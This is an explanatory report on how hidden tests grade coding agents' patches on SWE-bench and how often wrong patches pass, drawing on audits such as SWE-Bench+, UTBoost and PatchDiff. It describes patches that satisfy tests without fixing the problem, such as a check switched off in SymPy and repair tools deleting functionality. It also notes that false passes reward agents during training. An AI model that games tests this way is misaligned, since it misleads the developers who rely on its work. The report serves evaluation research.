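# Whether passing hidden tests means a coding agent's patch is correct

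## How hidden tests grade a patch, and the two ways the grade can be wrong

A coding agent is a language model that works inside a software project, where it opens files, runs commands, edits code and then submits its changes. Researchers and AI companies compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of programming tasks graded automatically, usually by running tests. A test is a short program that calls part of the code with a known input and checks the result. The agent is graded on *hidden tests*, which it never sees while it works. If all of them pass, the task counts as solved.

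Grading a patch with hidden tests takes little effort and is repeatable, and nobody has to read any code. But the tests check a program's behaviour in only a few cases, so an incorrect patch can pass them all. A correct patch can also fail a test for a reason that has little to do with the problem it was meant to solve.

Most of the vocabulary comes from GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code. A *repository* contains a project's files and the history of every change to them. Someone who finds a bug or wants a new feature writes an *issue* describing it. A developer with a solution proposes a change to the code by opening a *pull request*, which often includes new tests along with the fix. If the project's maintainers accept the proposal, they merge it into the repository. A *patch* is the change itself, written as a file that lists which lines to remove and add.

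### From a resolved issue to a grade

To build the *SWE-bench* benchmark, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged and that both resolved an issue and edited test files. They then ran each candidate's tests before and after the developers' fix, and discarded any task that failed to install or on which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

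In each surviving pull request, changes to files with a word like "test" in their path become the test patch. The remaining changes become the *gold patch*, the developers' own fix, which serves as the reference. Comparing test results before and after the gold patch is applied separates the hidden tests into two groups. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail before and pass after, so they check whether a patch fixes the problem. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both times, so they check that a patch has not broken something that used to work. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests but only one fail-to-pass test, so on a typical task a single test checks whether the reported problem is fixed.

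Grading an agent on one of these tasks runs as follows:

1. A script resets the repository to its state just before the pull request, when the problem still existed.
2. The agent receives this old code and the text of the issue, and writes a patch.
3. The script takes a clean copy of the old code, adds the developers' test files and applies the agent's patch on top. If the patch file is malformed, the script tries to repair the formatting. If that fails too, the agent scores zero on the task.
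4. The script runs the test files that the original pull request edited.
5. The task counts as solved if every fail-to-pass and every pass-to-pass test passes. A test missing from the results counts as a failure.

A patch gets no partial credit. Leaderboards and product announcements report the *solve rate*, the percentage of tasks on which an agent's patch passes. In 2023, the best model Jimenez and colleagues tried, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

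Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that the script in step 4 runs only the test files the pull request changed, so a patch can pass even if it breaks a feature that the project tests in another file. Step 2 is also vulnerable because the developers' fix is public, and an agent with the right access could look it up. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which documents the research group's own runs of the benchmark, says that it guards against this by giving the agent no network access and a copy of the repository with no history from after the issue.

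Later benchmarks have extended the design beyond the original 12 repositories. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists benchmarks that cover Java and other languages, issues that include images, and longer and harder tasks.

### What SWE-bench Verified changed

While using SWE-bench to track how well its models could work on their own, OpenAI noticed that some tasks looked nearly impossible. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had reported that one function accepts an argument called `copy` but ignores it. An agent could reasonably fix this by making the argument work. However, the hidden test requires a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers had settled on in a discussion the agent never sees.

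OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience to screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three of them independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how badly the issue underspecified the problem and on how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI took the most severe rating on each question and discarded any task that scored 2 or more on either. The screening flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and it removed 68.3% in all. OpenAI and the original SWE-bench team then assembled *SWE-bench Verified*, a set of 500 tasks, from the remainder.

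One objection among three annotators was enough to remove a task, so these percentages probably overstate how much of SWE-bench was broken, as OpenAI acknowledged. Still, GPT-4o's score with the best publicly available agent program rose from 16% on the full benchmark to 33.2% on the screened one. Part of that increase could come from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks at every difficulty level.

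Both of the annotators' questions were about whether a task was unfair to the agent. Nobody systematically checked whether the tests would accept a bad patch, though the form had a free-text field for other serious problems, and OpenAI mentions tests that are easy to game as something an annotator might note there. The "Verified" tasks were therefore screened much better for unfairness to the agent than for tests that accept bad patches. Even so, the screening missed many tests that reject correct patches, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 after an audit found them.

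### Why the tests for one fix do not define every fix

Developers write the tests in a pull request to show that their fix works and to catch later changes that undo it. They know what the fix looks like, and a reviewer will read it before it is merged, so they have little reason to test for mistakes nobody made or to worry that a test depends on some detail of the fix. The benchmark runs these same tests on patches that a different author wrote and no reviewer reads.

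Jimenez and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and tried to exclude tasks whose tests call a function or class that first appears in the gold patch, since no one could guess its name from the issue. But this filter does not catch tests that require a particular warning message or tests that check too little.

A task that OpenAI presented as a good example shows how little a test can check. In SymPy, an algebra library, a function called `kernS` crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The developers added one line to their tests, which checks that `kernS` now returns the right expression for exactly that text. An annotator gave this the best possible rating because it would cover all possible solutions. That is right for the question on the form, since any sound fix passes. But a patch that recognised only that string and still crashed on every other formula of the same kind would also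 pass.

Deciding whether a test's grade is wrong requires a definition of correctness that doesn't depend on the test. In this report, a patch is *correct* if it resolves the problem as the issue states it and breaks no existing behaviour. People often confuse this standard with one of two similar ones.

A patch can differ from the gold patch and still be correct, because the gold patch is one correct fix among several and often settles details that the issue leaves open. Wang and colleagues found inputs on which agents' patches behaved differently from the gold patch for 29.6% of the patches that had passed. They then examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged only 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. A difference from the gold patch is therefore a reason to look closer, but treating every difference as an error would reject many acceptable patches. Brand and Denain (2025) also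 point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that adding tests which only the gold patch can pass makes a task harder for everyone, and perhaps impossible.

The other is fitness to merge. A maintainer may turn down a correct patch because it duplicates code, ignores the project's conventions or lacks documentation. Those are good reasons, but hidden tests aren't designed to check for them, and a patch with such faults can still do everything the issue asks.

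The phrase "as the issue states it" makes the definition imprecise when an issue is vague. Two careful readers can then disagree about whether a patch resolves the issue, and testing can't settle the disagreement. Any count of wrong patches therefore includes some judgement calls, which is presumably why Wang and colleagues qualify theirs with the word "certainly".

A *false pass* is a wrong or incomplete patch that passes the hidden tests. A *false fail* is a correct patch that the hidden tests reject. The scikit-learn task above would produce a false fail for anyone who made the `copy` argument work. Wang and colleagues describe a false pass on another SymPy task. When automatic evaluation was switched off, creating a point with real coordinates raised an error about imaginary coordinates, because the check for imaginary numbers was faulty. The developers repaired the check, but an agent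 called CodeStory made the program skip it whenever evaluation is off. This removes the error in the issue and passes the hidden tests, so the benchmark counts the task as solved. But with evaluation off, the program now accepts points whose coordinates really are imaginary, which it used to reject.

### How the two errors combine in a solve rate

Suppose an agent hands in one patch per task. Let *c* be the share of tasks on which the patch is correct. Let *a* be the *false-pass rate*, the fraction of wrong patches that pass, and *b* the *false-fail rate*, the fraction of correct patches that fail. Correct patches that pass make up c(1 − b) of all tasks. The remaining 1 − c of the patches are wrong, and a fraction *a* of those pass as well, which adds (1 − c)a. The benchmark cannot tell the two groups apart, so it reports their sum:

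solve rate = c(1 − b) + (1 − c)a

Take 100 tasks, 60 correct patches, a = 0.25 and b = 0.10. The patches then divide like this:

| | Pass the hidden tests | Fail the hidden tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 54 | 6 (false fails) | 60 |
| Wrong patches | 10 (false passes) | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The leaderboard shows a solve rate of 64%, when the true rate is 60%. The tests misgraded 16 of the 100 patches, passing 10 wrong ones and failing 6 correct ones, but these errors mostly cancel in the solve rate. If a were 0.15 instead of 0.25, they would cancel exactly, giving the correct solve rate of 60% with 12 patches still misgraded. A benchmark can therefore rank agents reasonably well while being a poor guide to whether any particular patch works.

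The same table helps to separate three figures that reports on this subject tend to run together.

The *false-pass share* is the fraction of passing patches that are wrong, here 10 out of 64, or about 16%. This is the relevant figure when deciding whether to trust a patch that passed.

The *false-pass rate* is the fraction of wrong patches that pass, 10 out of 40, or 25%. It measures how well the tests catch wrong patches. Both figures have the same ten patches in the numerator but different denominators.

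The third figure is the share of tasks whose tests accept at least one wrong patch. The table shows only that this share is at least 10%, because ten tasks have already let one through. Suppose a researcher writes twenty deliberately wrong patches for each of the 100 tasks, and at least one passes on 50 of them. The resulting 50% depends on the number of attempts as well as the tests, and adding twenty more attempts per task could raise it but never lower it. It does not mean that half of the agent's passing patches are wrong, or that half of all wrong patches pass. Similarly, OpenAI's 61.1% is the share of tasks whose tests might reject some valid patch, and the fraction of correct patches that actually fail could be much lower.

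The false-pass share also depends heavily on the agent, even when the tests stay the same. With a = 0.25 and b = 0.10, a weak agent that solves 10 tasks in 100 correctly gets a solve rate of 31.5%, and 71% of its passing patches are wrong. A strong agent that solves 90 correctly gets 83.5%, which is below its true rate, and only 3% of its passing patches are wrong. A false-pass share measured on agents from 2024 therefore does not apply to agents from 2026.

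In practice, *a* and *b* also change. An empty patch never passes, because it leaves the fail-to-pass tests failing, but a nearly right patch may well pass. As agents improve, fewer of their patches are wrong, but the wrong ones may be wrong in subtler ways, which would raise *a*. The formula doesn't determine which effect is larger, so someone has to measure it.

### Earlier encounters with the same problem

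Researchers in automated program repair, a field that predates language models, found false passes about a decade ago. Their tools took a program with a failing test, tried many small edits and kept any edit that made all the tests pass. Researchers call such a patch "plausible" because it may or may not be correct. One prominent tool, GenProg, was reported to have fixed 55 of 105 defects.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined those patches and found a correct one for only 2 of the 105 defects. For 37 of the 55 supposed fixes, no reported patch produced the right output even on the inputs in the test suite. Some of the tests checked only that the program exited without an error code, not whether its output was right. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting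 functionality, which stops the failure because the faulty code no longer runs. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, and it found correct patches for 3 defects, one more than GenProg. They also reran GenProg on the defects it had patched wrongly, using corrected tests and extra ones that exposed the bad patches. It then produced no patches at all, so the better tests stopped the false passes but did not enable GenProg to find correct fixes.

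In the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured the effect under more controlled conditions. They gathered 998 buggy programs that students had submitted in a beginners' C course and gave each program two independent sets of tests, one written by the instructor and one mostly generated by a tool. They had GenProg and a second repair tool build patches using the instructor's tests, then checked the patches against the other set. The median patch passed all of the tests used to build it and 75% of the others. Smith and colleagues borrowed a term from machine learning and said that the patches *overfit* the tests. More thorough tests reduced the overfitting. The students also overfitted when they repaired their own programs. The programs were tiny, with reference versions of at most 24 lines, so the 75% figure is weak evidence about large projects,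 but their small size made it practical to give each one two thorough sets of tests.

The question came up again when language models were tested on short exercises. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) built a system called EvalPlus to add tests to HumanEval, a set of 164 problems that each ask for one Python function. ChatGPT generated around 30 tricky inputs per problem, and a program mutated these into many more. To pass, a model's function had to give the same output as a reference solution on every input. The average number of tests per problem rose from under 10 to 764, and GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. Two open models that had done no better than ChatGPT on the old tests overtook it on the new ones, so the weak tests had misranked models as well as inflated their scores.

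Those GPT-4 scores correspond to 145 and 125 problems out of 164. If the larger set of tests is always right, 20 of the 145 solutions that passed the old tests were wrong, a false-pass share of 14%. There were 39 wrong solutions in total, so the old tests passed 51% of them, which is the false-pass rate. Confusing the two figures would cause an error of almost a factor of four. Liu and colleagues also found that 18 of HumanEval's own reference solutions were defective. One rejected 31 December 1999 as an invalid date because it was missing a pair of brackets. Tests that compared answers with a faulty reference like that one would reject correct solutions.

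The EvalPlus method works well when nearly every input has one right output. It is harder to apply to a repository, where the reference is a gold patch and a correct fix may differ from it. Unlike the repair tools of 2015, which could run the tests any number of times while searching for a patch, an agent on SWE-bench submits its work without seeing the tests, so it can't search against them directly during grading.

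Training brings that kind of search back, because developers now use the same pass or fail result to reward agents and to train learned verifiers, which are models that judge whether a patch is correct. Every false pass then becomes an undeserved reward for the agent or a wrong label for the verifier.

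## The first audits: GPT-4's patches read by hand, and UTBoost's added tests

Two of the earliest attempts to count false passes on SWE-bench used very different methods. In October 2024, a team at York University in Toronto read one agent's passing patches alongside the gold patches. In 2025, another team had a language model write extra tests and ran them on the patches of dozens of agents. Later audits with stronger agents and better methods have superseded both projects, but the arguments about what makes a patch wrong began with them.

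### Reading 251 patches beside the developers' fixes

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) studied SWE-agent running on GPT-4, then the open-source agent with the highest solve rate on the SWE-bench leaderboard. It was listed as solving 286 of the 2,294 tasks (12.47%). The team kept only the 251 tasks for which the test logs showed that every test had passed. Three team members compared each patch with the gold patch and settled disagreements by discussion.

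They sorted the patches into six patterns. Two covered patches they accepted, which solved the problem either differently from the developers or more thoroughly. They called the other four suspicious: the issue text already contained the solution, the patch was incorrect, the patch was incomplete, or the patch edited a different file or function from the gold patch. They blamed weak tests for the incorrect, incomplete and misplaced patches, which made up 78 of the 251 (31.08%). Leaked solutions accounted for another 82 (32.67%).

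Aleithan's master's thesis (March 2025) gives a different count for the same 251 patches.

| Pattern | October 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Solution or hint in the issue text | 82 | 84 |
| Incorrect fix | 32 | 19 |
| Incomplete fix | 37 | 33 |
| Different file or function edited | 9 | 10 |
| Accepted as correct | 91 | 105 |
| Total | 251 | 251 |

The number of incorrect fixes fell by 13, although neither the patches nor the tests had changed. The share attributed to weak tests also fell, from 31.08% to 24.70%. Both figures are best treated as rough estimates because they depend a good deal on who reads the patches.

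Other papers tend to quote the solve rate after removing both groups of suspicious patches, which is 3.97% in the preprint and 4.58% in the thesis. The 3.97% is the 91 accepted patches divided by all 2,294 tasks. It combines three quite different subtractions, so quoting it alone could wrongly suggest that two thirds of the agent's success was illusory. Dropping the 35 patches without a confirming log lowers the rate by 1.5 percentage points, dropping the 78 blamed on weak tests lowers it by 3.4, and dropping the leaked solutions lowers it by 3.6. (The preprint also gives a rate of 5.49%, which keeps the 35 in.) If only the patches blamed on weak tests are dropped, 173 of the 251 remain and the solve rate is about 7.5%.

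### When the issue contains the answer

One of the leaks comes from Django, a framework for building websites. A user reported that database queries written over several lines lost part of their sort order, and included two lines of code as a temporary fix. An agent could copy those lines into its patch. In milder cases, the person reporting the issue only says where the change belongs. For instance, someone reported that password-reset links stayed valid after a change of email address, and named the function that should use the address.

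A patch copied from an issue may be correct, in which case even better tests should pass it. But such leaks make the solve rate a worse measure of the agent's ability, because copying a fix takes less skill than finding one. In the notation of the previous section, leaks raise *c*, the share of tasks on which the patch is correct, while weak tests raise *a*, the false-pass rate. Someone deciding whether to merge a patch should worry about *a* and can ignore where the fix came from.

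The two faults can also occur together, because a user's suggested fix may be wrong or incomplete. Sorting each patch into only one category hides such cases.

Counting every leaked task as a failure also assumes that the agent would have failed without the leak. Aleithan's thesis tested this with a different agent, AutoCodeRover running on GPT-4o. Of 94 tasks it had solved, 64 had some form of solution or hint in the issue. When Aleithan deleted that text and reran the agent, it still solved 39 of the 64. The other 25 probably overstate how many solutions depended on the leak, since agents vary from run to run and a second attempt at the unedited issues would also have failed on some tasks. On the other hand, a model that remembered the fix from its training data would not have needed the text. Even so, scoring all of the leaked tasks as zero is hard to justify.

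A smaller problem is that the thesis counts solutions that appear in the comments below an issue, on the grounds that models receive those comments as input. Agents on SWE-bench normally get only the issue's own text, so some of these leaks may never have reached them.

### Does a patch in a different file have to be wrong?

The preprint and the thesis both treat it as a sign that the agent failed to find the bug when it edits a different file from the one changed in the gold patch. The thesis gives an example from Matplotlib, a plotting library, where the developers changed `_axes.py` and the agent changed `cbook.py`. But `cbook.py` contains helper functions that the plotting code calls, so a change there can alter what `_axes.py` does. Programmers can often either repair a bad value where it arises or handle it where it causes trouble.

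There is also reason to doubt the thesis's description of these edits as irrelevant. Every passing patch made at least one fail-to-pass test pass, which an edit to unrelated code would not do unless the test was unreliable. The patch may still be a bad fix, but showing that requires finding an input it handles wrongly, and the file name is not evidence either way.

This affects only nine or ten of the 251 patches, but it matters more for a second experiment in the thesis. Aleithan collected 548 new tasks from issues filed after October 2023, when the training data of the newest model in the experiment ended, and removed any with leaked solutions. Four systems based on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then tried them. Reviewers rejected about 68% of the passing patches, which left the best system with a solve rate of 3.83%. Agents this weak can be expected to have a high share of false passes, but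 the 68% depends heavily on a doubtful criterion, because the most common reason for rejection was that the agent had not located the faulty files or lines.

Some of the "incorrect" labels are also doubtful. One Django issue asked for a way to go through an `OrderedSet`, a collection that remembers the order of its elements, in reverse. The class stores its elements as the keys of a Python dictionary. According to the thesis, the gold patch reverses the whole dictionary while the agent's patch reverses only the keys, so their outputs are entirely different. But going through a Python dictionary in reverse yields its keys in reverse, so two patches that fit this description would produce the same sequence. Running both patches would have quickly shown whether their outputs differ.

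### UTBoost: a language model writes the missing tests

For *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did run the patches. Their example of a false pass comes from seaborn, a library for statistical charts. Its `PolyFit` function fits a curve to (x, y) points, and the issue was a request for it to handle missing values. The developers' test blanks out five whole rows of a table, so that x and y are missing together, and checks that the curve is the same as when those rows are deleted.

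The gold patch deletes every row in which either coordinate is missing. A patch by an IBM agent removes missing values from the x and y columns separately and raises an error if their lengths then differ. In the developers' test, both columns lose the same five entries, so the lengths match, the remaining points stay correctly paired, and the patch passes.

UTBoost's added test uses a table of seven rows in which one x value is missing. The agent's patch is left with six x values and seven y values and stops with an error, even though the issue was about handling missing data. The result would be worse if one row lacked x and another lacked y. The lengths would then match, and the function would fit a curve through points whose coordinates came from different rows, without raising an error.

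The system finds such tests in stages. GPT-4o receives the issue, the developers' tests and an outline of the repository's files, and picks the three files where new tests most likely belong. It then narrows these to specific functions or classes, and then to specific lines. Finally, it reads the code around those lines and writes tests and the imports they need. Yu, Zhu and colleagues ran this last step 61 times per task, mostly at a high *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's output more varied. The cost averaged $1.60 per task.

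Each new test runs once on the repository with the gold patch and once with an agent's passing patch. If the results differ, the system flags the agent's patch as suspicious. The patch could still be correct, because a generated test may check for something that only the gold patch happens to do. Two authors, each with four years' experience in software testing, therefore read the test and both patches. The new test was added only if both agreed that the original tests were inadequate.

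This procedure gives firmer evidence than reading alone because it finds a specific input on which the patch goes wrong. It gives little evidence about the patches it doesn't flag, since a patch that agrees with the gold patch on every generated test may still fail on an input that GPT-4o's tests don't cover. The method also needs at least one passing patch to compare with the gold patch. When the study was done, about a quarter of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite (a subset of 300 relatively self-contained bug fixes) and about 18% of those in SWE-bench Verified had no passing patch from any agent.

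### Errors in reading the test log

While adding tests, Yu, Zhu and colleagues found that SWE-bench's grader sometimes misread the results of the existing ones. A test run produces a text log, and a short script for each repository, called a *parser*, extracts each test's name and result. Django prints some results over two lines, with the test's name on the first and a description followed by "ok" on the second. The parser read only the second line, so it recorded `test_immutable_content_type` under its description, "Regression for #9362". On another Django task, it failed to parse 55 pass-to-pass tests correctly.

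A wrong name can be harmless if the parser makes the same mistake every time, since the grader will still find a matching entry. But if a test drops out of the list, a patch can break it without penalty. The repaired parser changed the lists of required tests for 164 of the 300 Lite tasks and 271 of the 500 Verified tasks. After the correction, 64 patches on Lite and 79 on Verified changed from passing to failing.

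These false passes have a different cause from the seaborn one. The developers had written a test that the patch fails, but the grader's parser missed the result. Better tests would not have helped, because the same parser would have read their results too.

### Small corrections and a reshuffled leaderboard

The added tests exposed gaps in the original tests for 23 Lite tasks and 26 Verified tasks, or 36 different tasks in all, since some are in both sets. Yu, Zhu and colleagues present the Verified gaps as problems that OpenAI's 93 developers overlooked, which is a little unfair because OpenAI had not asked the developers to rate the tests for such gaps.

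| | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with insufficient tests | 23 of 300 | 26 of 500 |
| Wrong patches found by added tests | 170 | 92 |
| Wrong patches found by the repaired parser | 64 | 79 |
| Wrong patches in all, without overlap | 176 | 169 |
| Agents whose rank changed | 18 of 44 | 11 of 45 |

The total of 345 wrong patches (176 plus 169) covers more than 40 agents on each leaderboard, so the correction for any one agent is small. Amazon's Q Developer agent, first on Verified with 55.0%, lost seven of its 275 passing patches. The agent devlo, second with 54.2%, lost three of 271. Both fell to 53.6% and shared first place. UTBoost thus detected false passes in about 2.5% of Q Developer's passing patches and 1.1% of devlo's, which was enough to erase the difference between them. Many of the ranking changes occurred because agents were within a few tasks of each other, so a handful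 of corrections could reorder them.

On the 26 Verified tasks with known gaps, the added tests rejected 92 of 584 passing patches, nearly 16%. These tasks were selected because their tests had let a wrong patch through, so this larger percentage does not apply to the benchmark as a whole.

### Why a later paper counts 10 tasks instead of 26

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a later project, with the same first author as UTBoost, that writes tests against plausible wrong fixes. It credits UTBoost with strengthening only 10 Verified tasks, compared with UTBoost's own count of 26, probably because the two projects used different patches. *SWE-ABS* counts a task as strengthened only if the new tests reject at least one patch that had passed, and it takes those patches from the 30 leading agents as of December 2025. UTBoost used patches from 45 agents on the December 2024 leaderboard.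 If none of the newer agents makes the mistake that an added test was written to catch, the task isn't counted, even though the original tests still have the gap. UTBoost's tests rejected 105 of the newer agents' 11,041 passing patches, just under 1%.

### The same 54 patches under both methods

Both audits include SWE-agent with GPT-4, which had 54 passing patches on Lite, so their results can be roughly compared. Aleithan read the patches by hand and attributed nine of the passes to weak tests: two patches were incorrect, five were incomplete, and two made changes in a different place from the gold patch. On the corrected leaderboard of Yu, Zhu and colleagues, the agent's solve rate falls from 18.00% to 17.33%, a loss of two patches. The share of false passes is therefore 17% in Aleithan's audit and 4% on the corrected leaderboard.

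The hand count of wrong patches probably includes some correct ones that differ from the developers' fix, and UTBoost's added tests probably miss some wrong ones. Aleithan also tried to confirm the manual judgements with tests written by GPT-4. These tests ran on 31 of the patches flagged for weak tests, and only six of the 31 failed any. The other 25 may be correct, or GPT-4 may not have found the inputs that break them.

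## PatchDiff: testing where an agent's patch behaves differently from the developers' fix

GPT-4's tests failed to break most of the patches that Aleithan had judged wrong, so either the judgements or the tests could have been faulty. Wang and colleagues tried to make both more reliable. Their tool, PatchDiff, gives a language model the agent's patch and the gold patch and has it write a test on which the two behave differently. A person then examines that difference and decides whether the agent's patch is wrong. The study, published at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2026, covers all 877 passing patches that three agents (CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands) produced on SWE-bench Verified.

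### Running the test files that the benchmark skips

Before generating new tests, Wang and colleagues ran every existing test file in the repository, not only those the pull request had edited, once with the agent's patch and once with the gold patch. They looked for tests that passed with the gold patch but failed with the agent's, then reran those tests 20 times with the gold patch to exclude flaky ones, which pass or fail at random. They also ignored failures that concerned only coding conventions, such as stray spaces at the ends of lines.

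Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed at least one of the remaining tests. Counting them as failures lowers the three solve rates by 4.5 percentage points on average. One of the 68 was CodeStory's patch for a Django issue about encoding session data in an older format when a certain setting is on. The patch passed the tests in the edited files, but its encoding was incompatible with Django's existing function for decoding that format, which another test file covers.

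This is probably the most reliable number in the study. The pull request didn't touch these test files, so they are unlikely to depend on details of the gold patch, and a patch that fails one has usually broken something that worked. A few of the 68 might be defensible, because an old test can also be too strict, such as by requiring the exact wording of an error message. Benchmark maintainers could fix most of this problem by running tests they already have.

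### How PatchDiff searches for a difference

If the gold patch is correct, any wrong patch must behave differently from it on some input. The difficulty is finding that input in a large project, where most of the code has nothing to do with either patch. PatchDiff skips patches that are identical to the gold patch apart from comments. For the others, it works as follows:

1. It runs all the developers' tests under each patch and records every chain of calls from a test to a function that either patch changed. The first function in a chain that lies outside the test files becomes a *target function*. Developers call it directly in their tests, so they probably have definite expectations about what it does.
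2. It keeps at most ten targets, preferring those separated from the changed code by the fewest calls.
3. For each target, it collects the files containing the functions in these chains, as they stood before the fix, and cuts out unrelated functions. It marks the lines where existing tests call the target.
4. It sends GPT-4o mini, a relatively cheap OpenAI model, this code, both patches and the shortest chain of calls under each. The prompt tells the model to work out how the patches affect the target and then write tests that pass under one patch and fail under the other. The model writes ten test files per target.
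5. If a file shows no difference and some of its tests fail under both patches, the model receives the results from the gold patch and repairs those tests so that they pass under it. It gets up to two rounds of repair.
6. It discards tests that reach the changed code through some function other than the target. It runs the rest 20 times under each patch, and keeps a test only if it passes all 20 times under one patch and fails at least once under the other.

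Step 4 is the main difference from UTBoost, in which Yu and colleagues had a model write tests from the issue and the existing code. A model given both patches can target the exact condition under which they behave differently. Step 1 limits the search because, if no developer test reaches the changed code, PatchDiff has no chain to start from and cannot write a test for it.

The filter in step 6 can also let through tests that fail at random. A test that fails in 5% of runs, whichever patch is in place, would get through nearly half the time. This doesn't seem to have mattered much in practice. When Wang and colleagues later examined 77 of the patches by hand, they blamed an invalid test in only two cases, both times because it used an input that the program was never meant to handle.

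They also compared PatchDiff with two general-purpose test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, on the 133 patches with a compatible version of Python. PatchDiff found a difference for 56 of these patches, and the other two found none. However, Pynguin usually crashed and produced tests for only three patches, and CoverUp produced tests for 40. Much of PatchDiff's advantage came from being able to run on these projects, so the comparison is weaker evidence for its approach than it would be if all three tools had run reliably.

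### A check switched off instead of repaired

The SymPy task sympy-22714, about points with imaginary coordinates, provides a good example of a differentiating test. SymPy normally simplifies expressions as soon as a user enters them, but the user can turn this off. With simplification off, creating the ordinary point (1, 2) raised an error that imaginary coordinates are not permitted.

The original check computed `im(a)`, the imaginary part of each coordinate *a*, and raised an error if Python treated the result as true. The imaginary part of the coordinate 1 is zero, which Python treats as false, so the check normally raised no error. But with evaluation off, `im(1)` stayed an unsimplified expression, which Python treats as true regardless of its value, so the check rejected every numerical point.

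The gold patch asks whether the imaginary part is known to be something other than zero, which works with or without evaluation. CodeStory's patch keeps the old check and puts it inside a condition, `if evaluate:`. With evaluation off, the three versions of the code treat two points like this:

| Point | Original code | Gold patch | CodeStory's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | Error | Accepted | Accepted |
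| (*i*, 1) | Error | Error | Accepted |

The developers' new test covers only the first row. It creates the point (1, 2) with evaluation off and checks that this raises no error. Other tests in the same SymPy test file use imaginary coordinates, but only with evaluation on, where CodeStory's patch keeps the old check. PatchDiff's test covers the second row by creating the point (*i*, 1) with evaluation off, which raises an error under the gold patch but not under CodeStory's.

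The test proves only that the patches behave differently. CodeStory's patch is wrong because the original code rightly rejected (*i*, 1) and the issue includes no request to change that. The SymPy documentation also supports this conclusion. For points, the `evaluate` flag controls whether decimals such as 0.5 are converted to fractions, so someone who turns it off to keep their decimals has no reason to expect SymPy to accept imaginary coordinates.

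### How often the patches differed, and why

PatchDiff found that 260 of the 877 passing patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the gold patch. The existing developer tests had missed the difference in 215 of these.

| Solve rate | CodeStory | Learn-by-interact | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 62.2% | 60.2% | 53.0% |
| Without patches that fail any developer test | 57.0% | 55.6% | 49.2% |
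| Without patches that PatchDiff found to differ | 44.0% | 40.8% | 38.6% |

Scores in the last row average 17.3 points lower than those in the first. Learn-by-interact's lead over OpenHands also shrinks from 7.2 points to 2.2, which Wang and colleagues take as a further reason to doubt the benchmark's robustness. But the last row counts every difference in behavior from the developers' fix as an error, so it cannot serve as a corrected leaderboard.

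To find out what caused the differences, the team sampled 77 of the 260 patches. They broke each patch and its gold patch into separate behavioural changes, matched the changes that served the same purpose, and identified the one that made PatchDiff's test give different results on the two patches.

In 36 cases (46.8%), both patches changed the same behaviour but did it differently. In 21 (27.3%), the agent changed something the developers left alone, often by handling extra kinds of input. In 16 (20.8%), the two patches had no change in common because they took unrelated approaches to the problem. Only four differences (5.2%) arose because the agent left out something the developers did.

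*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), by contrast, reports that around 20% of passing patches lack some functionality of the gold patch and just over 10% contain unrelated changes. These figures are not directly comparable with PatchDiff's, because they cover discrepancies found in the patches themselves, whereas PatchDiff registers only differences that one of its tests exposes. PatchDiff would therefore miss an omission in code that GPT-4o mini's tests never exercise.

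### Why a difference need not be an error

In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) treat a difference in behavior between two patches as strong evidence of an error only when the program is supposed to handle the input and the expected result follows from the requirement. The point (*i*, 1) meets both conditions.

Sometimes the gold patch is wrong. In Python, a tuple (a fixed list of values) with one element needs a comma, as in `(1,)`, but a SymPy function that generates Python code was leaving it out. The developers' fix adds a comma before the closing bracket of every tuple, so an empty tuple becomes `(,)`, which is not valid Python. Learn-by-interact's patch correctly produces `()`. Wang and colleagues use this pair to illustrate how two implementations can diverge. Anyone who treated the gold patch as the standard would mark down the better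 patch.

The team therefore judged all 77 sampled patches by hand. The first author read the issue, both patches, and the results of the developers' and PatchDiff's tests, consulting a second author on ambiguous cases. A patch counted as correct if it met the requirements stated in the issue without introducing errors.

They found 22 patches (28.6%) certainly wrong. Eleven fixed the reported problem but broke something else, as CodeStory's patch did with points. Six fixed the problem only for some inputs. In scikit-learn, for example, a clustering method crashed when one of its settings was a fraction between 0 and 1, and with Learn-by-interact's patch, certain fractions still caused an error. Three made an unnecessary, harmful change, such as a repeated line in Django that put duplicate entries in a list. Two contained plain coding mistakes in branches that the developers' tests never reached.

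Eight of the 22 wrong patches were wrong because the agent changed behaviour that the developers had not. Wang and colleagues suggest that reviewers treat such changes as a warning sign. The sample gives this only mild support. Of the 21 patches with such changes, 8 were wrong (38%), compared with 14 of the other 56 (25%), and that difference could easily be due to chance.

Only four patches were certainly correct. The team could not decide about the remaining 51, two thirds of the sample, because their correctness depended on details missing from the issue.

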